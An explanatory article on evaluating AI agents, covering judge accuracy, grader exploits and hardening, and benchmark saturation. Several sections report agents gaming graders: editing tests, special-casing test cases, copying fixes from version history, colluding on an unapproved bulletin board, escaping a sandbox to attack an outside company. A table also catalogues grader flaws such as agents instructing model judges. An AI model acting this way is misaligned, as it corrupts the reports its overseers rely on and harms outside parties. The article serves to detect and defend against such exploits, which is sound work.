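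To estimate how many cheats the judge misses, experts can grade the trials it flags and a random sample of those it doesn't. If 2% of trials contain cheating, a random sample of 100 from all trials will include about two cheats, which is too few to measure how many the judge misses. Reading only the flagged trials reveals false alarms but no misses. Suppose a judge flags 50 of 789 trials, and experts confirm cheating in 15 of those. They then read a random 100 of the 739 unflagged trials and find one more cheat. That suggests the judge missed about seven cheats in total, so it caught roughly 15 of 22, or 68%. This estimate is very rough because it relies on one observed miss, and the experts would need to read many more unflagged trials to improve it.

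Pooled figures can also hide a weak judge. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) checked four judges against two human annotators and reports a pooled precision of 0.91 and recall of 0.86. But in one group of 15 items, the judge found 8 positives while both annotators found 11. With groups that small, each wrong verdict changes accuracy by almost 7 percentage points.

### Reading transcripts to check the grader

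People read too slowly to grade every trial, but reading a sample can show whether the grader works. Anthropic says it doesn't take a score at face value until someone has examined the evaluation and read some transcripts. When a trial fails, the reader checks whether the agent made a real mistake or the grader rejected a valid solution. But transcripts become less informative if developers reward good-looking reasoning during training, because a model can learn to write such reasoning without relying on it.

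Software can select the transcripts most worth reading. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 with web search on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions, it flagged correct answers if the model had visited a known answer site, if the transcript contained the words "last exam", or if another model classified the answer as coming from an online source. People read every flagged transcript and marked the confirmed cases as wrong. Starace and colleagues similarly searched their agents' logs for forbidden websites and, after a manual review, gave 10 of 646 runs a score of zero.

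Both searches were for undeserved credit, so they could only lower scores. An evaluator who also wants to find false failures has to read some failed trials, including ones no filter has flagged.

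## Graders that an agent can exploit, and how to harden them

When Anthropic published its original take-home as an open challenge in January 2026, some of the programs submitted on the first day seemed to need fewer than 1,300 cycles. Anthropic found that none of these were valid because, in each case, a language model had modified the tests to make the problem easier. Reading the transcripts could have caught this, but a well-built grader prevents it by leaving the agent nothing useful to modify.

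### Altered tests in the public challenge

Anthropic's example of such a change looks much like ordinary debugging. The simulator still contains code for several processor cores, although Anthropic deliberately allows only one. A model finds this code, spreads the work over several cores and gets no speedup. It traces the problem to the one-core limit and raises the limit as if fixing a bug. The cycle count drops, but only because the simulated chip now has more cores. The person who submits the program may not know that anything is wrong.

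Anthropic now advises participants to tell their agents not to change the tests folder, to take the cycle count from the official script in that folder, and to confirm before submitting that the folder matches the original. The project's change log shows that Anthropic also replaced a link in the folder with a separate file. The link had served as the "frozen" copy of the simulator but apparently pointed to the copy that participants work with, so an agent could have changed the simulator while the tests folder still matched the original.

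Participants have to run these checks themselves, but Paradigm enforces similar protections on its leaderboard. A submission is a Python program that writes instructions for the simulated chip. Paradigm runs the program in a sandbox only to obtain the list of instructions. It then checks that the list uses only permitted parts of the chip and simulates the instructions with trusted code. The submitted Python never runs during scoring, so it cannot change the simulator or the cycle counter.

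Paradigm also repeats the task with nine fresh random seeds, which determine the input numbers, and counts the worst result. Suppose a program is fast on one set of inputs in five and slow on the rest. If the best of nine runs counted, it would get a fast score about 87% of the time (1 − 0.8⁹). When the worst counts, it gets a fast score about once in two million attempts (0.2⁹). Fresh inputs also make precomputed answers useless. An agent could still exploit a bug in the trusted simulator, which may be why Paradigm also bans solutions that exploit the harness.

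### Eight kinds of flaw

The flaws in the public challenge are common in agent benchmarks. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, reviewed known cases of agents exploiting graders and sorted the causes into eight classes. They also wrote a checklist of 30 questions for benchmark designers. The table gives the main repair for each class:

| Flaw | How an agent can benefit | Main repair |
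|---|---|---|
| No isolation | It can change the environment in which grading happens | Copy its work to a separate machine and grade it there |
| Answers within reach | It can find the reference solution in its files or online | Keep solutions off its machine and limit internet access |
| Agent's text run as code | It can run its own commands inside the grader | Read the text as data and reject unexpected formats |
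| Instructions to a model judge | It can tell the judge to give a good grade | Mark off its text clearly and check verdicts against fixed rules |
| Weak text matching | A wrong answer passes because it contains the right word | Require exact matches for short answers and test the matcher on wrong ones |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | It can satisfy a condition that is easier than the task | Run an agent that submits nothing and fix any task that gives it points |
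| Trust in the agent's output | It can write the result that the grader reads | Recompute the result outside its environment |
| Excessive permissions | It has powers that the task doesn't require | Grant only the access that each task needs |

An agent that submits nothing passed 38% of the τ-bench airline tasks. Running such an agent takes little effort and would have exposed the problem. Excessive permissions rarely break a benchmark by themselves, but they make other flaws worse. For example, internet access does no harm unless the agent can find something useful online.

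NIST describes real cases of two of these flaws. CAISI discovered that agents had found the solution to a hacking challenge in a configuration file accidentally left within their reach. On CVE-Bench, agents have to attack a server through one specific software vulnerability, but the grader checks only for the effect, such as whether the server stops responding. GPT-4o passed one task by overloading the server with data, without using the vulnerability.

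Isolation is hard to achieve because the grader has to run the agent's code to test it. For the login bug, the repaired website could run on one machine while the tests try to log in from another. The agent's code could then answer login attempts but couldn't reach the program that counts the passes. SWE-bench instead runs its tests in the same container as the agent's code and accepts the reported results. The harness restores the original test files first, but other files the agent adds can still affect the results.

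Restoring the test files stops the simplest exploit. NIST found five models editing tests on SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini most often, but none gained anything because the harness undid the edits before grading. Neither restored files nor a separate machine would stop an agent from writing code that rejects blank passwords only for alice's account, since that exploit relies on a gap in the tests themselves.

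### Answers in the version history

Benchmarks built from old bugs can also leak answers through a project's git history. If the agent's copy of the project includes commits made after the bug report, the agent may be able to read the original fix.

Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model reported to score 81.4% on SWE-bench. It got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying fixes from the version history. Without those passes, its score would be about 61%. Its true score is probably somewhat higher, since it might have solved some of those tasks without copying.

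CAISI looked for the same behaviour in its own logs. It found cases where Claude Opus 4 had viewed later changes, including a change to tests related to the bug it was fixing, but none where it had read the fix itself.

Reading the version history doesn't in itself break a rule. Engineers often do it to find out why someone wrote a line of code, and NIST mentions no instruction against it. AISI's definition of cheating requires going outside the task's scope or breaking its rules, so an agent that finds the fix in files it received arguably hasn't cheated unless the instructions excluded the history. NIST still treats the behaviour as cheating in its evaluations, because an engineer fixing a new bug can't look up the eventual fix. The pass is invalid either way, but it is evidence of a dishonest model only if the model knew the history was off limits.

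The evaluator can avoid the question by deleting the later history, as Epoch AI does, and keeping the older history, which a real engineer would have.

### An automated audit of ten benchmarks

Checking 30 questions by hand for every new benchmark takes a lot of work, so Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, a system that has a coding agent do it. The agent first maps how the benchmark runs and which of the grader's inputs a tested model can influence. It then searches for the eight kinds of flaw and tries to build an exploit that gets the highest possible score without doing the tasks. The exploit has to work in an official run of the benchmark, using only information and actions available to a tested model.

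Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack on ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench and OSWorld, and it reported 219 flaws. Its exploits reached near-perfect scores on nine of the ten without solving a single task. The exception was AgentBench, whose tasks are so varied that one exploit didn't work on all of them.

How many tasks each flaw affects matters more than the number of flaws. Most flaws affected either a single task or the whole benchmark. A designer could fix dozens of task-specific bugs and barely lower the share of exploitable tasks if one benchmark-wide flaw remained. The near-perfect scores most often came from a lack of isolation or from reliance on output that the agent could have written.

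### Patching and retesting

Wang and colleagues then had a second coding agent repair the benchmarks. The agent used BenchJack's exploit and list of flaws to patch each benchmark, and BenchJack then attacked the new version.

Testing a patch only against the exploit that prompted it would have been very misleading. After one round of patching, the original exploits almost never worked. But when BenchJack searched for new exploits, the share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable.

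After up to three rounds, fewer than 10% of tasks on those four benchmarks were exploitable, and BenchJack could no longer exploit WebArena or OSWorld. Wang and colleagues credit the benchmarks' original designs, which isolated the agent's environment well, scored by fixed rules and read results in a strict format. On such a benchmark, a flaw is usually a specific mistake that a patch can correct. If the agent and the grader share an environment, the agent can look for another route to the grader after a patch closes one, so the designer would have to move the grader out of that environment.

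The explanation makes sense, but the evidence for it is limited. Wang and colleagues chose the four benchmarks for further rounds because the first patch had worked on them, and explained the difference afterwards. SWE-bench Pro also only partly fits the explanation, since they list poor isolation as one of its major flaws. And when BenchJack finds no exploit, that shows only that one system failed to find any. Claude Code powered both the attacker and the defender, so the two could miss the same flaws. A stronger model might still find an exploit in WebArena, so designers should repeat the attack as models improve. They should also rerun the reference solutions after every patch.

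### Do models use these flaws?

The near-perfect scores BenchJack reached with its exploits show how far a score could be inflated, but they aren't evidence that published scores are inflated. BenchJack searched the benchmarks' source code specifically for exploits, while a model in an ordinary trial is working on a task and often has no access to the grader.

CAISI's logs partly support this objection, since successful cheating was rare on most of its benchmarks. But models tried to cheat much more often. On the hacking benchmark Cybench, every model tried to guess the secret answer on at least one task, and some did so in most of their attempts. The answers were hard to guess, so none of the guesses worked and the scores were sound.

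*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often models cheat by giving agents tasks that they can't pass honestly. Zhong and colleagues altered the tests in tasks from SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench to contradict the task description. If a function should return 4, for example, one version of the tests required 5, and another required both 4 and 5. For SWE-bench, they kept only altered tests that both the original human fix and the unrepaired code failed. The agents could see and edit the tests, but their instructions told them not to make edits and to stop and report any flawed test, so every pass meant that the agent had cheated.

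GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong expected value. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%, and o3 passed 49%. On LiveCodeBench, which has short, single-file problems, GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% of the tasks with one wrong value. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 also used methods that left the tests unchanged, such as writing code to detect a particular test.

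Zhong and colleagues also tested several ways to reduce cheating:

- Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to almost zero but lowered scores on the ordinary tasks.
- Making the tests read-only kept honest scores up and worked well against Opus 4.1, but didn't stop an agent from writing special code for each test.
- Stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating on the contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks from 92% to 1%, and o3's from over 85% to 33%. On SWE-bench the wording mattered less, with GPT-5 cheating on 66% of the contradictory tasks under looser instructions and 54% under strict ones.
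- Letting the agent end the trial by reporting a faulty task cut GPT-5's rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but helped much less with Opus 4.1.

The option to report a fault takes little work to add, and ordinary benchmarks need it too, because some of their tests accidentally reject every legitimate solution. AISI once gave a model a cybersecurity task that was impossible because of a configuration error. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert.

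These models are old now, and rates from impossible tasks probably overstate cheating on ordinary ones, where an agent can pass honestly. The newer *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids the second problem by planting exploits in ordinary Terminal-Bench tasks. Software can then detect when an agent uses one, without a human reader or a model judge, but this only measures the use of planted exploits.

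### Cheating rates of current models

Newer models still cheat, though at different rates. In July 2026, AISI reported that every model it had checked for cheating had tried to cheat in cybersecurity evaluations. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, over 475 runs each. AISI found no clear trend with capability and suggests that training methods matter more. It also found that asking a model afterwards is a poor check, because models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

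The most recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios, keeps the test items private, and reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

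Small differences in this ranking mean little. Each scenario makes up 4% of the average, so a model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others scores 4%, about the same as a model that cheats occasionally in all of them. According to Faisal, the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, which is still far below 62.8%.

Gray Swan also uses a broad definition of cheating. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a file that another team was using. The agent behaved badly but didn't fool a grader, so the tracker's rates aren't estimates of how often models would exploit a coding benchmark. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

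Because models cheat at such different rates, an exploitable benchmark can rank them wrongly. Suppose two models can each solve half of the tasks honestly. On the remaining tasks, one cheats in 0.8% of trials and the other in 62.8%, and every cheat works. The first scores 50.4% and the second 81.4%, although they are equally skilled. If all models cheated at the same rate, cheating would inflate their scores without changing their ranking.

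Agents can also learn to cheat from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. When agents knew that any work that passed the visible tests would count, 33% cheated in the first round. After seeing a teammate's successful cheat, 94% did. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. An evaluator who runs many trials at once therefore has to isolate the agents from each other as well as from the grader.

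That kind of isolation failed in July 2026 during ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Faisal reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Agents in the benchmark also escaped from their offline sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

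## What a perfect pass rate means

Isolation and careful grading make it more likely that an agent earned its passes, but they can't make an evaluation useful if every strong model passes everything. A score of 100% on such a saturated evaluation has several possible explanations, some of which have nothing to do with skill.

### Why 100% can't rank models

Test designers often describe the chance that a model passes a task with a logistic curve:

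P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Ability and difficulty are on the same scale. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty passes half the time, and each further unit of ability multiplies its odds of passing by about 2.7. The amount that one trial reveals about ability, called its information, is P(1 − P). This table applies both formulas to 50 equally difficult tasks:

| Ability minus difficulty | Pass rate | Information per task | Chance of passing all 50 |
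|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | almost 0% |
| 2 | 88% | 0.10 | 0.2% |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 40% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.002 | 88% |

An evaluator needs about 14 tasks with a 98% pass rate to learn as much as from one task with a 50% pass rate.

Suppose one model's ability is 4 units above the difficulty of every task and another's is 6 units above. The stronger model fails only about a seventh as often, yet in a single run of the 50 tasks, both get a perfect score 36% of the time. Another 5% of the time, only the weaker model does. On tasks with a difficulty midway between the two models' abilities, the weaker model would score about 27% and the stronger one about 73%.

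A perfect score also can't show improvement. If last year's model and this year's both pass everything, the new one could be slightly better, vastly better or a little worse. This problem arises whenever all the tasks are far too easy, even though real tasks vary in difficulty and need more than one kind of ability.

This has misled people comparing real models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that many of the benchmarks first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Claude Mythos Preview were close to saturated, so they didn't show that the released version of Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 at first failed to impress the code review startup Qodo because Qodo's tests asked for code in one step and missed the gains on longer tasks.

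### What a perfect score does establish

A perfect score still limits how often the model can be failing. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of n independent passes in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f ≈ 3/n

After 50 passes and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 6%. Lowering it to 1% takes about 300 passes with no failures, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. At a 6% failure rate, a job with 20 steps that must all succeed would succeed only 29% of the time.

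The bound holds only if the 50 passes are independent. Ten tasks with five trials each don't count as 50, since a model that can do a task once will probably do it again. The bound also applies only to tasks like those in the test. Fixing 50 login bugs is weak evidence of how the model would handle an unusual security flaw. Finally, the bound limits how often the grader would reject the model's work. If the grader accepts wrong solutions, the real failure rate is higher than the rejection rate.

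### Four explanations and how to check them

| Explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| The tasks are too easy | Run older and weaker models, then try harder tasks of the same kind |
| The answers leaked | Run fresh tasks of matched difficulty |
| The agent exploited the grader | Read passing transcripts and score an agent that does nothing |
| The suite is a regression test | Break something on purpose and see whether the score drops |

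If a much weaker model also gets 100%, the tasks are probably easy. If only the newest model does, the evaluator has to rule out leaks and exploits before calling the score progress.

A large drop in score on fresh tasks points to leaked answers. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of software attacks. The model scored 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. Some of the 61-point drop may come from harder tasks, so it doesn't measure how much the model remembered. But it does show that the 100% overstated how well the model handles vulnerabilities nobody has written about.

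More than one explanation can apply to the same score. An agent might find 40 of 50 tasks easy, remember the answers to seven and exploit the grader on three. Transcripts from those 40 tasks would look honest, so the evaluator should read transcripts from the tasks that people find hardest.

### Suites that a model should pass

Anthropic distinguishes capability evaluations, which measure what an agent can do well, from regression evaluations, which check whether it can still do what it used to. A capability evaluation should start with a low pass rate, while a regression evaluation should stay close to 100%, so that a drop signals that something has broken. Once an agent passes nearly all of a capability suite, the developer can keep running it as a regression suite. The video-editing company Descript regularly runs one suite of each kind for its agent.

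Even a good agent sometimes fails a regression test by chance. The model that is 4 units above every task fails at least one of the 50 tasks in 60% of runs, even though it hasn't changed. A developer can save time by rerunning a failed task before investigating it, because a task that normally passes 98% of the time would fail three reruns in a row only about six times in a million.

A small suite also misses small regressions. If an update moved a model from 6 units above the tasks' difficulty to 4, the model would fail about seven times as often but still pass all 50 tasks 40% of the time. The developer needs more tasks or more trials to catch such a change.

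### Tasks that no trial passes

A pass rate of 0% over 100 trials gives as little information for ranking models as 100%, but it usually means the task is broken. Anthropic describes one such fault from an audit of Terminal-Bench. If a task asks for a script without specifying where to save it, and the tests check only one location, an agent can write a correct script and fail every time.

The evaluator can start by running the reference solution. If that fails too, the task or the grader is broken. If it passes, the evaluator can then check where the trials failed. If a hundred different programs all stop at the same missing file, that suggests an unstated requirement. The problem is more likely to be hard if the programs produce different wrong results.

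A sound task can have a pass rate of zero. By the same calculation as before, 100 failures in 100 attempts are compatible with a success rate of up to 3%. The test protocol may also be what prevents success, as it was when GPT-5.4 had to write Whitespace programs without tools. Those tasks were sound, but an evaluator who saw only that result might have discarded them.

### Saturation below 100%

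If some tasks are broken, scores can level off well below 100%. In the six months before OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's audit had found serious faults in 82 of the 500 tasks. If no model could pass those, the highest attainable score would be 83.6%, less than 3 points above the best model's score.

Such a ceiling can make fast progress look slow when scores are near it. In the logistic model, with all tasks equally difficult, going from 74.9% to 80.9% takes 0.35 units of ability if the ceiling is 100%, but 1.25 units, over three times as much, if the ceiling is 83.6%.

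But models can score above the apparent ceiling of 83.6% because they can pass faulty tasks. Anthropic's June 2026 system card, which jc-aiwiki's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* reproduces, reports 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview and 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5.

Leaked answers don't seem to explain the whole rise. *Section 6*, a summary of the capabilities chapter in the Mythos Preview system card, reports that the model's gains remained when Anthropic filtered out tasks the model seemed to have memorized, however strict the filter was. Leaks may still have contributed, because a filter can miss some memorized tasks.

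Wrong answer keys have the same effect as faulty tests. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found that 16 had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. A model that answered all 99 correctly would score about 84%, so one that scored 95% must have given some wrong answers.

### How common saturation is

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) classed 29 of 60 text benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated. They call a benchmark saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest attainable score. If the top models are indistinguishable but not close to that score, the paper calls this stagnation, which a better generation of models may end. SWE-bench Verified looked saturated in February but turned out to have room for about 15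 more points.

To measure saturation, they compare the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / standard error of the difference

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap between the models is small compared with the noise, and close to 0 when the gap is large. An index of 0.7 or more counts as high. The index doesn't account for whether scores are near a ceiling, so it can't distinguish saturation from stagnation.

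The result also depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues estimate the noise. Because benchmark sizes vary widely, they use the square root of the number of tasks instead of the number itself. For a benchmark with 500 tasks, a best score of 95% and a fifth-best score of 93%, their method gives an index of 0.92, which is very high. Using the actual number of tasks would give 0.17, which is low. When they tested this choice on their own data, only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same category. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are saturated.

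Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those over five years old, though this trend wasn't statistically significant. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, but partly because the saturation formula uses the standard error, which shrinks as the number of tasks grows. Benchmarks curated by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

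Akhtar and colleagues also found no sign that private test sets prevent saturation. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence. The finding is still plausible, because secrecy protects against leaked answers but doesn't stop models from getting better at the task.

A benchmark's owner can decide in advance what to do when scores cluster. *IBIB* (2026), a benchmark of business AI systems, had a rule that triggered a review when this happened, and four of its seven suites triggered it. Three systems scored exactly 100 on one suite, and four tied at 95.5 on another. The maintainer confirmed the saturation but didn't change the scores or weights, since doing so after seeing the results would have invalidated the comparison. That protects the ranking from manipulation, but it also means that more than half of the suites in the published average hardly separate the best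 systems.

Transcripts can still distinguish models after their scores have converged. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) had judges compare pairs of transcripts from saturated benchmarks, and these comparisons predicted performance on harder tasks better than the saturated scores did. But the method systematically underestimated the reasoning models that arrived in early 2025, so it was least reliable when a new kind of model appeared.

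### Nearly perfect, but not every time

When single-try scores approach 100%, evaluators can require consistency across repeated tries instead. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) does this with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Its measure of consistency would work for code too, although it isn't a coding benchmark and the models had no tools.

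The questions come in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variants that change details such as names, order or layout but require the same skill. Kelly and colleagues ran every question six times and used the results to estimate the chance that four runs of all four questions would be correct, which takes 16 right answers out of 16. These are the results for the five best of the 18 models:

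| Model | One run of one question | Four runs of one question | Four runs of all four questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Average | 96.9% | 95.5% | 85.8% |

Inconsistent answers to the same question explain little of the fall from 97% to 86%. Requiring these models to get the same question right four times lowered their scores by 1.4 points on average. Requiring them to get the three related questions right as well lowered their scores by almost 10 more points. Much of that second drop comes simply from having more questions to get right. If a model has a 95.5% chance of getting each question right all four times, and its failures on different questions are independent, it will get a whole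 family right 83% of the time.

GPT-6.2 Astra's results barely varied between runs. Its chance of getting a question right at least once in four runs was 97.9%, only 0.4 points above its chance of getting it right all four times. Nearly all of its errors were therefore on questions it got wrong in all four runs. Those questions could reveal real blind spots or have mistakes in the answer key. When Kelly and colleagues had a model audit the failures, it flagged 3% of all wrong answers as possibly defensible. That share could be higher for the best model, because it makes few real errors.

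Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed in all six runs, and the other half came from questions it sometimes got right. Retrying can help an agent that fails at random if it has a way to check its answer, but it doesn't help with questions the agent always gets wrong. More reasoning helped a lot with text and symbols but much less with images, which accounted for most of the errors.

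The stricter measure separates models better. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points on whole families. The gap is more than four times as wide on whole families, while the confidence intervals are only about three times as wide. Refusals exaggerate the gap slightly, since Opus 5.5 would have scored 4.4 points higher if they had counted as correct.

Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model from an earlier group had failed it, so the 86% doesn't estimate how often these models get everyday questions right. Individual testers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but nobody tested whether they could get all four versions right four times. Without that comparison, we can't claim that people are more reliable than these models on this test.

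The equivalent for a coding evaluation would be to write several versions of the login bug, with different function names and code layouts, and test the model on each one several times. The evaluator should report consistency across runs separately from consistency across versions. The 3/n limit would still apply to a perfect score on this stricter test, and repeated runs of one version would not be independent evidence about the others.

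### Saturated safety tests

AI developers publish system cards, which report safety tests of a new model. A high score on some of these tests is good news. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. The share of attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. This gain of under 4 points means that attacks succeeded about one-eighteenth as often. OpenAI retired two older prompt-injection tests because recent models had saturated them. It also uses regression tests to check that Astra still resists jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) found in earlier rounds.

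A high score on a test for dangerous capabilities is bad news. A developer can use an easy test to rule out a capability, because a model that can't complete one necessary step of building a weapon can't guide someone through the whole process. If the model passes, the developer can no longer make that argument, but the pass doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, since the test leaves out most of the process.

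Hacking tests reached this point early in 2026. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a forum post about the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, reports that the model solved about 100% of Cybench's tasks at least once in 30 trials. That measure is lenient, since a model with a 10% chance of solving a task on each trial would have a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 30. But Anthropic concluded that it could no longer use current benchmarks to track progress in hacking.

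METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic based its conclusion about automated AI research mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the relevant tests. Even if all 16 had agreed, the same calculation as for 50 tasks would allow about 17% of similar employees to disagree. The respondents also work for the company whose model they were judging.

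By September, Anthropic had stopped running its automated AI research tests because recent models had beaten the best human results on many of them, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic still rates the risk as low, but with less confidence than before, partly because its most concrete tests have saturated. It now relies on its researchers' daily experience with the model, the overall trend in capabilities, and CoBench, a test in which a model must find the causes of real problems that Anthropic's engineers have solved. Anthropic expects any model that could replace its research staff to score at least 85% on CoBench. Mythos 5.1 scored lower, so the test can still rule out that capability if the 85% threshold is right.

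In biology, too, Anthropic has moved from automated tests to tests that involve people. For Claude Mythos Preview in April, it left out the chemical and biological tests that Opus 4.5 had already saturated. It relied more on experts who tried to misuse the model and on uplift trials, which compare people working with and without the model's help. In June, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 couldn't replace rare experts in developing new weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. For Mythos 5.1, it described its automated biology tests as "necessary but not sufficient".

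Human tests still leave room for higher scores, but they are noisy. Two of the chemistry experts who tested Mythos 5.1 rated its help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, while a third expert gave it zero. With panels this small, one person's rating can change the overall result. Human tests are also slow and expensive to repeat for every new model. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 decision, points out Anthropic's dependence on them.

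Developers also have to decide what to do when a saturated test gives a worrying result. On a test of the ability to run online influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safety training scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher risk level. Anthropic judged the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and used simulated people as targets. Those are good reasons to doubt the score, but they don't show that the model is below that risk level.

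OpenAI treated uncertainty differently in August. Drawing on tests and experts, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" the highest level of hacking ability in GPT-6 Astra, and it tightened its security before it had a firm answer. In September, it concluded that the model had reached that level.

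## Keeping an evaluation hard as models improve

When strong models pass every task, the evaluator needs harder ones. Making tasks harder in a way that tests the intended skill takes more work than just lowering scores, which a vague task description or a broken grader can do.

### Finding where the model stops

A working procedure has four steps:

1. Run the strongest available model several times, with more time and tokens than an ordinary trial gets.
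2. Read the transcripts to find where it stops making progress.
3. Confirm with a reference solution or human attempts that better work is possible.
4. Write new tasks that start from that point, and run the model on them again.

Hume built version 2 of the take-home this way, starting it where Claude Opus 4 began to struggle. There was already evidence for step 3, because some people had ignored the time limit on version 1 and submitted optimizations Hume hadn't anticipated.

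An evaluator who sets too small a budget will misjudge where the limit is, as Hume nearly did with the transposition problem. The budget can also change which model is strongest. In *FrontierCS 2*, Mang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested 12 agents on 48 computer-science research tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash led at the smallest cost limits, and Claude Opus 5.5 led at the largest. DeepSeek's lead depends on how they priced its tokens.

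For a test that ranks models, step 3 requires only one working solution, however long it took to write. For a hiring test, people must also be able to do the work in the time allowed, which is why Hume had colleagues try the puzzles.

Skipping step 3 can fill a benchmark with broken tasks. Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, audited the production record of Terminal-Bench 3. No agent had honestly passed 125 of the 639 scored tasks. For these, they looked at whether the reference solution passed, whether an empty submission failed, and what happened when an agent tried to pass by any available route:

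| Finding | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The reference solution passed and no other fault appeared | 78 |
| There was too little evidence to tell | 21 |
| The reference solution failed | 14 |
| Infrastructure errors caused at least half of the failures | 8 |
| Agents could pass only by exploiting the grader | 4 |

Even the 78 may not be hard for the right reason. For 53 of them, the record contains only one run of the reference solution, and agents may have got stuck installing software before they reached the intended problem. The agent runs in the record cost $105,933, or about $166 per scored task, not counting people's working time.

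Lue Chee Lip and colleagues also suggest giving the agent increasingly large hints, though they haven't yet run this check. If a small hint is enough for the agent to succeed, it may have failed earlier because the task left out information rather than because it lacked skill. Hume's hint to Opus 4.5 about the achievable cycle count was a simple version of this check.

### Selecting the tasks that a model failed

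A cheaper way to make a hard test is to run a model on a large pool of tasks and keep the ones it fails, but the resulting test makes that model look worse than it is.

When an evaluator keeps only the tasks a model failed, some of those failures are bad luck. Suppose model A passes each of 100 tasks half the time. It fails about 50 of them in one run, and the evaluator keeps those. On a rerun, A will pass about 25 of the 50, so its score on them will rise from 0% to 50% even though the model hasn't changed. Keeping only tasks that A fails five times in a row would help, since only about three of the 100 would be kept by chance. The evaluator should also discard the runs used for selection and score every model on new ones.

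The test also targets one model's weaknesses, and new runs don't fix that bias. Suppose models A and B each always fail 20 of 100 tasks, and ten of those are the same. Both score 80% overall. On a test made of A's 20 failures, A scores 0% and B scores 50%, however often the evaluator repeats it.

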